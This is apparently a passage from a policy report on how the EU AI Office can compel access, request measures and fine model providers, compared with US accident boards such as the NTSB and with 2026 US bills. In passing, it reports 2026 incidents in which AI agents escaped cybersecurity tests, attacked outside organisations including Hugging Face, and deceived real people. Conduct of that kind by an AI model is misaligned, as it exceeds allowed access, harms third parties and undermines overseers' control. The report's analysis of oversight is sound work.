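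Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to meet its basic duties. It may also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can face a fine. Officials cannot switch a model off themselves, so a company willing to pay the fine could in theory keep selling it for a time.

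A provider may instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

Companies have a right to be heard at each serious step. Article 94 gives them the protections of EU product law, under which an authority must normally give its reasons and allow at least ten working days for a reply before it imposes a measure. The protections are stronger before a fine, when the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read nearly all of the evidence in the Commission's file under confidentiality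 terms, but not the Commission's internal documents.

Under Article 101, the Commission can then fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done any of the following:

- broken the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- ignored a request for information, or given a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested
- refused access to a model for evaluation.

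The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Article 101 applies the same maximum to all four grounds for a fine, although Christoph gives a lower one for refused requests and refused access. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose one.

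The 2026 amendments gave the Office some powers over AI systems that it does not have over the models inside them. Readers can compare the two sets of powers in Osborne Clarke's text.

| | General-purpose models | Systems built on the developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | The provider must answer | The company must answer only if the request is a formal decision |
| Access | The model, its source code and its weights | The system, with explanations |
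| Inspection of premises | No mention | Yes, with a court's permission where national law requires it |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Article 101 mentions them but authorises only fines | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same for most breaches; 7% or €35 million for banned uses of AI |
| Publication | No duty to publish decisions | The Office must publish its decisions and name the company |

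The lack of a publication duty for models is the strangest of these differences. The Commission would have to publish its main reasons for fining OpenAI over ChatGPT, but not for fining it over the model that runs ChatGPT, although it would have obvious reasons to announce that fine.

### Stopping a release in a hurry

The ordinary procedure takes months at best. In emergencies, the Commission's July rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and have evidence that on first view shows a breach. This power is the closest European equivalent of Lutnick's letter about Fable 5, but officials would have to identify a breach of the Act to use it.

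The power may be legally weak, however. It appears in rules that the Commission wrote to carry out the Act, while Articles 88 to 94 and 101 do not mention interim measures. Under the Act, those rules were to contain "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A company whose launch the Commission blocked could argue that a new power to ban a model is neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers restricting a model and that EU product law already allows urgent action without a prior hearing. The Commission has not yet used the power, so no court has considered the question.

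### What changed on 2 August 2026

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and a company could refuse its request for access to a model.

In spring 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, EU institutions wanted access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI offered the Commission its new GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that European regulators still depended on companies to volunteer access. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos. A Commission spokesperson promised that once it had those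 powers, the Commission would secure access to Mythos if it needed it.

On 2 August 2026, Articles 88 to 94 and the fines in Article 101 came into force. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and a tool for complaints about AI systems. An employee can therefore report a violation directly to the institution that can punish it, unlike one reporting to California's emergency office.

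Companies that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to make it comply, until 2 August 2027. They could keep selling it for another year with little risk of a fine over its documents.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts who can warn the Office about a dangerous model. The panel is a small evaluation body with a statute and a mandate but no power to act. Its 60 members, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, serve two-year terms. The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began.

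Under Article 90, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to vote for an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Members can start preparing one at any time, without a request from the Office.

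Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers to look into the matter raised in an alert, but it does not have to. The Office must evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete. The alert does not count as complete if the Office asks for more information, which it can do at any point before it decides.

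The Office has to decide what to do about an alert, but it has little duty to respond to the panel. An English hospital has to give HSSIB a fuller answer. The Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses to help the panel get information from a company or to lend the panel's experts to a national authority, but the article on alerts contains no such requirement. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but the transparency rules do not mention alerts. Thirty-one experts could therefore warn that a model helps people build a biological weapon, and the Office could close the alert two weeks later without telling the public that it had received one.

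Alerts still have some practical force. An official who closes one leaves a record that will look very bad if the risk turns into a disaster, and dozens of experts will know about it. An alert also helps the Office justify an evaluation, since Article 92 lists alerts as a typical reason to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can also evaluate a model on its own initiative.

The panel depends on the Office for evidence too. If it wants documents from a developer, a third of its members must support the request, and the Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Without the documents, the panel may struggle to write a well-reasoned alert.

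Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, worried about the panel's expertise before the Commission had chosen the panel's members. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) describes how the member states used their right to approve the rules to insist on national quotas. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets at least one member if a suitable candidate applies, and none gets more than three. At least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 members, must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 seats for the rest of the world. Few people outside the companies have tested frontier models, and many of those who have are in Britain and the United States. Quotas may make governments readier to trust the panel's advice, though, and the Commission can depart from them if the panel would otherwise lack the right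 expertise.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first serious case came before its powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether a more formal step would follow.

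The first formal step came in late August, when the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about 20 on copyright and training data. The recipients included Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* also reports that the Commission sent guidance on how outside evaluations of models should work.

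This looks like a deliberate choice to start with routine supervision. Christoph had recommended something similar in May, arguing that questioning every major provider would set a baseline and expose gaps early. Questioning them all also makes it harder for any one company to complain that the Commission has singled it out.

The Office asked more pointed questions in October. Virkkunen called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October and spoke about agents that their developers had lost control of. On the panel's advice, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission also asked whether the hacks had affected organisations in the EU. Press accounts describe the panel's contribution as advice, and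 none mentions a qualified alert, so the panel's first visible influence came because a commissioner asked for its opinion.

The Commission has described its October questions more cautiously than some outlets, which called them an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

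The Commission can already request documents and evaluate models without opening proceedings. Proceedings are the formal route to a fine, so opening them would mainly show the companies and the public that the Commission thinks a fine is possible.

### Does the research exemption cover an escape?

The companies' best defence is Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Because the hacks happened during tests, some lawyers think the Act does not apply.

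A Commission official gave Punto Informatico the opposing view. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but that the Act starts to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That is a generous reading of the text. Under the Act, a company puts a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the course of business, and a model that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone. Nor does an accidental escape fit well within the exclusion's exception for "testing in real world conditions", because the Act uses this phrase for planned trials, in which a company tests a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to collect data. The Commission would have a better case against a company that had knowingly given its agents open internet access, as Britain's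 institute did.

A stronger argument starts from the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of such models. The word "development" suggests that lawmakers expected these companies to manage risks inside their laboratories too. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory the Commission would use the escape as evidence that the company's risk management was inadequate, rather than regulate the test itself.

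The companies could answer that the exemption would mean very little if Article 55 brought every laboratory experiment back under the Act. Both have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes promises to reduce risks, report safety incidents and correct problems. Signing the code cannot extend the Act to activity it excludes, but having signed, the companies would find it harder to say that they had never expected to answer for such incidents.

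Whether the exemption applies may depend more on the facts than on the theory, because it covers only the time before a model goes on the market. If European customers could already use the model the agents ran on, the company would have to argue that a private test of a released model is still exempt, and little in the text supports that argument.

The companies also have a defence based on timing, because the hacks took place before the Commission gained the power to issue fines under Article 101 on 2 August 2026. EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Commission may therefore need to show a failure that continued after that date, such as weak controls that a company had not fixed. It could also fine a company for answering its questions falsely, since it sent them after its powers began.

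The research exemption may also delay the Commission's access to new models. If the exemption means what the lawyers say, the Commission can compel access only once a model is on the European market. Britain's institute has no power to compel access, but it often tests models before their release. The Commission may therefore see a new model later than the institute does, even though the Commission's access power is the strongest in the world. For a model with downloadable weights, access could come too late to matter, since nobody can recall the copies.

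### Political will, staff and trade

Almost every enforcement step is optional for the Commission. It may request information, evaluate models, ask companies to take measures and fine them, but nobody can easily force it to open a case. Its firm duties mostly protect the companies, by giving them notice, hearings and access to the file.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests that it will use its powers over AI companies, but slowly. The Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, that December and imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, two years later. Christoph thinks the early proceedings changed behaviour well before any fine, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality saw officials asking detailed questions. AI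 companies may react in the same way. But if a decision about models from the summer of 2026 took as long, it would come in late 2028, when few people would still be using them.

The AI Office also has fewer people than the platform team had. In the spring it had more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Britain's institute has more people than the safety unit and does not have to draft legal decisions that will hold up in court.

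The Office needs specialist expertise as well as enough staff. Virkkunen told reporters in October that the models had become so advanced that evaluating them was getting harder and required first-rate experts and enough time. The Office has appointed an Oxford professor, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can hire outside evaluators. But it competes with the companies for the same small group of experts, and it has to turn away some who have worked with them.

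Most of the companies the Office supervises most closely are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. Bloomberg expected formal investigations to raise tensions further. The US has retaliated against individuals before. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the country over what it called censorship of American speech. One of them was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who signed the decision creating the AI Office.

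This pressure is harder for the Commission to resist because it also negotiates trade for the whole EU. The commissioners who would approve a fine on OpenAI would have to deal with any tariffs that followed. A separate agency could say that trade was outside its remit, but *Meroni* makes it difficult to give an agency that much discretion. The Commission also wants Europe to have its own models. Virkkunen has called faster development of European foundation models the most important goal, so American companies can argue that their regulator also sponsors their competitors.

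The statute does protect the Office against one kind of pressure, a foreign government asking companies to withhold their models. In September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute, the companies could comply without breaking British law. If it asked them to defy a formal decision from Brussels requiring access, they would risk a fine, though they could avoid it by not releasing the model in Europe.

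In the current case, binding commitments may suit everyone better than a fine. For example, if OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside experts check how they contain their agents, the Commission could make that promise enforceable under Article 93 without having to win the argument about the research exemption. The companies would avoid a formal finding against them, and Washington would have no fine to object to. Christoph warns, however, that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, other providers will conclude that the Office does not want a fight.

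## Three older US bodies whose findings do not bind

Governments have tested frontier AI models for only about three years, too short a time to show what a statute guarantees over decades. Three American bodies outside AI have longer records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, and the Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents at chemical plants. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on new technology until 1995. Congress created all three by statute but gave none the power to require anyone to follow its advice.

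### A reply within 90 days

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation and made it a separate agency in 1974. The department regulates much of the transport system, so an honest investigation may have to criticise it. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* quotes the lawmakers' view that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The President nominates the NTSB's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The NTSB has access power because it can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it has no response authority, as its chairman told Congress in NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). It does not write operating rules or license anyone.

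Section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to give the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a formal written response to each of its recommendations within 90 days. The response must state whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none of it. It must also include a timetable for what the department accepts and its reasons for any refusal, and the public can read it.

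The duty covers the regulators inside the department, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), but not manufacturers, railroads or state governments. The Board can only ask these other recipients to reply, and that request is the first tip in its guidance to them, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. The Board asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 for urgent matters.

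Congress has had to reinforce the duty several times. According to GAO's *Need for Improved Action on Railroad Safety Recommendations*, a 1978 report by Congress's auditors, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) often missed the 90-day deadline or sent no timetable. In 2002 Congress passed a law, reproduced in a note to the U.S. Code, telling the department's pipeline regulators to "fully comply" with a duty that already bound them. Since 2008 the Secretary has also had to report to Congress every year on each open railroad recommendation (Federal Railroad Administration, 2023). The NTSB sends two congressional committees its comments on the Secretary's annual report, under a rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*. The department still does not have to adopt any recommendation, but its refusals are regularly reported to Congress,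 which can change the law.

### What the 82% counts

The NTSB usually measures its success by its acceptance rate. By the end of 2025 it had issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed more than 13,000, and recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82% of the closed cases. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. This narrow range suggests that each figure covers all recommendations to date, so one bad year has little effect on it.

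The NTSB decides when to close a recommendation and how to grade the outcome. It counts a closure as acceptable if the recipient adopts the recommendation in full or takes an alternative the Board thinks good enough. The acceptance rate leaves out open recommendations, however long they have been open. About 10,700 acceptable closures would be 68% of everything the Board has issued, but this figure is rough because the Board counts a closure for each recipient but counts each new recommendation only once. For 2025, the annual report lists 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable, a rate of 90%. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, a web page updated in August 2026, gives 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%.

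The annual report also lists recommendations to federal transport regulators that remain open after a reply the Board found unacceptable. In these cases the regulator has replied, as required, but has not done what the Board recommended.

| Recipient | Closed acceptably in 2025 | Closed unacceptably in 2025 | Still open after an unacceptable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
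| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

If the Board counted all 197 as failures, its long-run rate would fall only to about 81%. Most recipients adopt most of what it recommends, but the record is much weaker for some regulators and for recent recommendations. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), journalists at the University of Maryland's Howard Center, found that the FRA had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations it received from 2015 to 2024. Some of the 81 were recent, and the NTSB says closing one usually takes several years, but five is still very few. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly a quarter of the recommendations sent to the FAA since 2000 were either closed with an unacceptable response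 or replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

A regulator can act at once when the danger is obvious and the remedy is easy to apply. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In March the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations on separating helicopters from airliners there, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The final report, in January 2026, made 50 more recommendations. In July the Board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, was publicly pressing for action on those still open (NTSB, 2026).

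### Trains that stop themselves

The NTSB's longest campaign was for positive train control, a system that tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The Board issued its first recommendation on automatic train control in response to a 1969 head-on collision between two commuter trains at Darien, Connecticut, which killed four people and injured 43.

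The NTSB repeated the advice for nearly four decades. In 1987, in *Safety Recommendation R-87-16*, it told the head of the FRA that it had investigated 50 major train collisions since 1967 and that an automatic system could have prevented most of them. Four recent collisions had killed 19 people. The letter complained of more than ten years of "unfulfilled expectations" and "minimal action". The NTSB closed its earlier recommendations, classing the response to them as unacceptable, and replaced them with one calling for a federal rule covering all main lines. In 1990 it put train control on the first edition of its Most Wanted List, which publicises the improvements it thinks most urgent.

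In the 1990s the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) compared costs with benefits, using figures from the railroad industry and the signal workers' union, and concluded that the accidents avoided would not justify requiring the system everywhere. It proposed instead to look for busy or hazardous routes where the system would be worth the money. This was the kind of reasoned refusal that the duty to respond should produce. A later estimate supported the FRA's argument. When it wrote the rules that Congress had ordered, it estimated that the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. An accident board looks for what would have prevented a particular crash, while a regulator has to ask what else the money could buy, and this is one of the better reasons for not making a board's findings binding.

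On 12 September 2008 a commuter train near Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, ran past a red signal and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people, including the commuter train's engineer, and ambulances took 102 injured passengers to hospital. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12*, the engineer missed the signal because he was texting, and the lack of positive train control contributed to the accident. His last message went out about 22 seconds before the impact. The track curved, so the crews could not see each other until four or five seconds before the collision, too late to stop.

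Congress was already working on a rail safety bill, which became the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 five weeks after the crash. NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* links the act directly to Chatsworth. The act required the largest freight railroads and railroads running regular intercity or commuter passenger service to install train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals. According to *Trains*, James Hall, a former chairman of the Board, later said it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to move Congress.

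As the first statutory deadline approached, the railroads were far behind, and Congress postponed it to 2018 and allowed companies that met certain conditions until 2020, according to Metro Magazine. On 29 December 2020, two days before the last deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that train control was running on all 57,536 miles of route where the law required it. Two weeks later, NTSB (2021) announced that it would close three key recommendations on the subject, and counted 154 accidents since Darien that train control could have prevented. Those accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, and the Board had issued 82 recommendations about them, according to Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*.

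### What the replies achieved

A smaller recommendation, about mobile phones, shows how the duty to respond works. In May 2002, two freight trains collided near Clarendon, Texas, while one engineer was on his mobile phone. The NTSB asked the FRA to regulate phone use by train crews. The NTSB report on Chatsworth describes what followed.

The FRA replied in October 2003 that the railroads' own rules were sufficient. At a meeting the next March, its staff suggested that a federal rule would be almost impossible to enforce but referred the question to an advisory committee. The Board graded this response acceptable. The committee decided it was not ready to consider a rule, and in March 2007 the Board changed the grade to unacceptable. Eighteen months later the engineer at Chatsworth, whose company had such a rule and had already warned him about breaking it, was texting when he passed the signal.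 The FRA issued an emergency order restricting phones 25 days after the collision. In 2009 the Board closed the recommendation as "Acceptable Alternate Action" and said it was disappointed that the FRA had not acted sooner.

The Board's method counts that closure towards the 82%, even though the regulator first turned the recommendation down and adopted it only after 25 deaths. The emergency order might not have saved the passengers had it been in place, since this engineer ignored an existing rule, but the case shows that the acceptance rate does not measure harm prevented.

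The replies did put the FRA's reasons in writing, so after the crash the Board could cite a specific refusal and its date. They probably also helped Congress legislate quickly, because the Board had already described the remedy and the FRA had already explained why it would not require it. But the duty to reply could not make the FRA use its power to regulate. Only Congress could overrule the FRA's choice, and it did so 38 years after the first recommendation.

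### The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board is modeled on the NTSB but is smaller. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 created it as an independent agency with five members, powers to subpoena evidence and enter plants, and no power to regulate. The same law requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the labor secretary, who oversees workplace safety, to answer the Board's recommendations to them within 180 days, a longer deadline than the one for NTSB recommendations. They must give reasons if they decline all or part of a recommendation.

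The statute established the board, but the Clinton administration left it without money in the mid-1990s and gave its work to the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The board opened in January 1998, after Congress appropriated funds. Its budget is now about $14 million a year, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's.

The Chemical Safety Board has issued around a thousand recommendations and closed more than four-fifths of them. That figure is not comparable with the NTSB's 82%, because a closed recommendation may be one that the recipient refused. The board's best-known failure concerns combustible dust, the fine powder that can explode in factories. In 2006 it asked OSHA for a national standard. In February 2008 sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. The House passed a bill that April to force OSHA to write the standard,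 but the Senate did not. OSHA began the work itself in 2009 and dropped it in 2017. The board had the same kind of evidence as the NTSB and a disaster in the same year, but Congress passed no law in response.

The board has often been short of members. From May 2020 until early 2022 its chair, Katherine Lemos, was the only one. Its rules normally require three members for a vote but lower the number when fewer are in office, so she could legally act as the whole board. A backlog of investigations built up, and the EPA's inspector general, who also audits the board, warned about the vacancies. With one member, the board also lost the check that its five seats are meant to provide, in which members of different backgrounds and parties test each other's conclusions.

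President Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed closing the board. In 2025 his administration tried again, arguing that the board duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA, and asked for money only to wind it down. Congress kept funding it each time, including for fiscal 2026. The duplication argument does not account for the reason Congress separated the NTSB from its department, which is that a regulator is a poor choice to investigate an explosion if its own weak inspections contributed to it.

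A statute can also bind the body it creates. The 1990 law required the board to make companies report accidental chemical releases, but the board wrote no such rule for more than 25 years. Environmental groups sued, and in February 2019 a federal judge gave the board 12 months to issue one. The rule, which took effect in 2020, requires companies to report serious releases within eight hours. Nobody could bring a similar case about the US center's halted model assessments, because no law required the center to publish any.

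### The office that lost its money but kept its law

Of the three, the Office of Technology Assessment had the subject closest to an AI evaluator's. Congress created it in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technology before lawmakers had to decide about them. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it and appointed its director. Committees asked for most of the studies, and Congress sometimes ordered one by statute. In a 1976 rail safety law, for example, Congress asked the office to judge how well existing railroad safety laws were working.

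The office published about 750 reports in 23 years. It usually set out options instead of recommending one, and nobody had a duty to respond. Supporters thought it had influence because it worked for Congress, so its staff could explain a finding to the committee drafting the bill. Critics found it slow, because a full study could take two years, and some Republicans thought it biased after its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans.

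Republicans won both houses in November 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. For fiscal 1996 they gave the office, which cost a little over $20 million a year, only enough money to shut down, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law, without staff or a budget. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the Senate did not agree. Congress's auditors had meanwhile built up a technology assessment team, which took over some of the work.

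This is the reverse of the Nixon administration's failed attempt to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, when a statute stopped the executive from ending a programme that Congress still wanted. A statute does not protect an agency from Congress itself, which can end the agency's work by leaving it out of one spending bill. That is much easier than repealing a law, because the annual bills have to pass anyway and few members will vote against a whole budget to save one small office.

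### Protection from dismissal

A President who can dismiss a body's members can change its work without closing it. Congress tried to prevent this at both accident boards with statutes that let the President remove a member for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's Democratic vice chairman, without giving such a reason, and Brown sued. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump also dismissed Democratic members of the agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products. In all he has dismissed dozens of officials who had statutory protection.

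The Supreme Court took up the question in the case of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Since 1935, the precedent *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause, on the theory that their work was closer to that of a legislature or court than to that of the executive. The Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him and be removable by him at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, and the majority treated all of these as executive acts.

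On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

The Court did not rule on the accident boards, and it declined to define the limits of executive power. The best argument for the NTSB is that it only investigates and advises. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, and the NTSB's recommendations compel nobody. But the NTSB also hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and mariners whose licences have been suspended or revoked, and it received 284 such cases in 2025. This role closely resembles the in-house judging that counted against the FTC. The Chemical Safety Board hears no appeals, though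 it can issue subpoenas and now has its reporting rule.

Neither board can be confident of winning. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public. The Court had earlier recognised an exception for expert boards without substantial executive power, but it came from *Humphrey's Executor*. In practice, the President can probably now remove members of either board at will.

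Under the ruling, a future AI testing body that only tests models and publishes results would have at least an argument for protecting its head from dismissal. That argument would largely disappear if Congress also let the body block a release or fine a developer. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head and whom that head may appoint. The director of the US center is probably an inferior officer. The administration removed one appointee from that post after four days. Older decisions allowed such protection for some inferior officers, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* puts those decisions in doubt.

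The Congressional Research Service lists other tools available to Congress. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, and a law can require a minimum number of members, or the vote of at least one member from the minority party, before an agency acts. These rules can also leave an agency unable to act. The NTSB needs three members for a vote and had four when it issued its latest annual report, so two dismissals would leave it unable to vote on a major accident. Staff completed 1,418 of its 1,436 reports in 2025 under delegated authority, but the Board itself votes on the most important ones.

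The executive can also weaken a protected body without dismissing any member. According to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, departures and a government-wide hiring freeze cut the agency's staff from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 416 in September 2025.

### Past harm and predicted harm

Accident boards such as the NTSB investigate harm that has already happened and that nobody disputes, an advantage no statute can give AI evaluators. At Chatsworth, four witnesses on the station platform said the signal had been green, but the electronic logs had recorded red, and the NTSB's tests showed that nobody on the platform could reliably see a red light a mile away. An evaluator who reports that a model could help someone make a pathogen has no crash to reconstruct. The developer can reply that the test was unrealistic or that its safeguards would have worked, and both sides may be reasoning in good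 faith.

The train control record is therefore less encouraging for AI evaluators than it seems. The NTSB could cite actual deaths, yet Congress passed a law only after 38 years and a particularly bad collision. A warning about something that has never happened would normally carry less weight. The Office of Technology Assessment, which did study the future, had less legal protection in practice than either accident board.

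AI also changes faster than railroads. A recommendation about train brakes made in 1970 was still correct in 2008, but developers replace a frontier model within months. A 90-day reply would arrive after the 30 days that the June 2026 order gives officials to examine a model, and quite possibly after the model's release. An AI version of the duty to respond would need a deadline of days for urgent findings. It might also need a rule that the developer wait for the answer, which would go beyond a duty to respond.

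The NTSB also writes to regulators that already have the power to act. Its advice on trains went to an agency that could have ordered the recommended change at any time. No federal agency has general authority over the safety of AI models, so if the US center found a dangerous ability in an American model, Congress would have to decide who must respond before it could set a deadline.

The analogy is much closer for the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems or deceived real people during tests. Those incidents left logs, and an investigator could establish what happened and why nobody stopped it sooner. An accident board for AI could do this with powers much like the NTSB's. It could also study near-misses. After the Washington collision, NTSB staff went through years of position data to find earlier close encounters between helicopters and airliners.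 That data existed before the crash, and a body responsible for looking for precursors might have found the pattern in time.

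## US bills that would tie a finding to an official response

The NTSB can send its advice to regulators with power over transport, but no federal agency has a general power over AI models. Three proposals from 2026 would create such a power and connect it to the people who test the models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a July House bill, relies on federally licensed private verifiers. The American AI Security Act, from November, gives the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, relies on private evaluators without a licence and leaves the decision to a judge.

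Suppose a large American developer plans to release a model in two weeks. A tester finds that the model can effectively help people with little training make a pathogen spread more easily, and that anyone can get past its safeguards within an hour. The developer disputes the finding and keeps its release date.

### From a verifier to the Commerce Secretary

The FRONTIER Act began as a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June, two days after Trump's order on voluntary reviews. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, that draft would have written the US center into statute and stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI described it as the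 best federal framework so far, but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the limits on state regulation, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In July the sponsors introduced the 74-page FRONTIER Act, which overrides fewer state laws and leaves out the center.

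The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, gives developers more duties as they grow. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. An incident includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is killed or injured, so the definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

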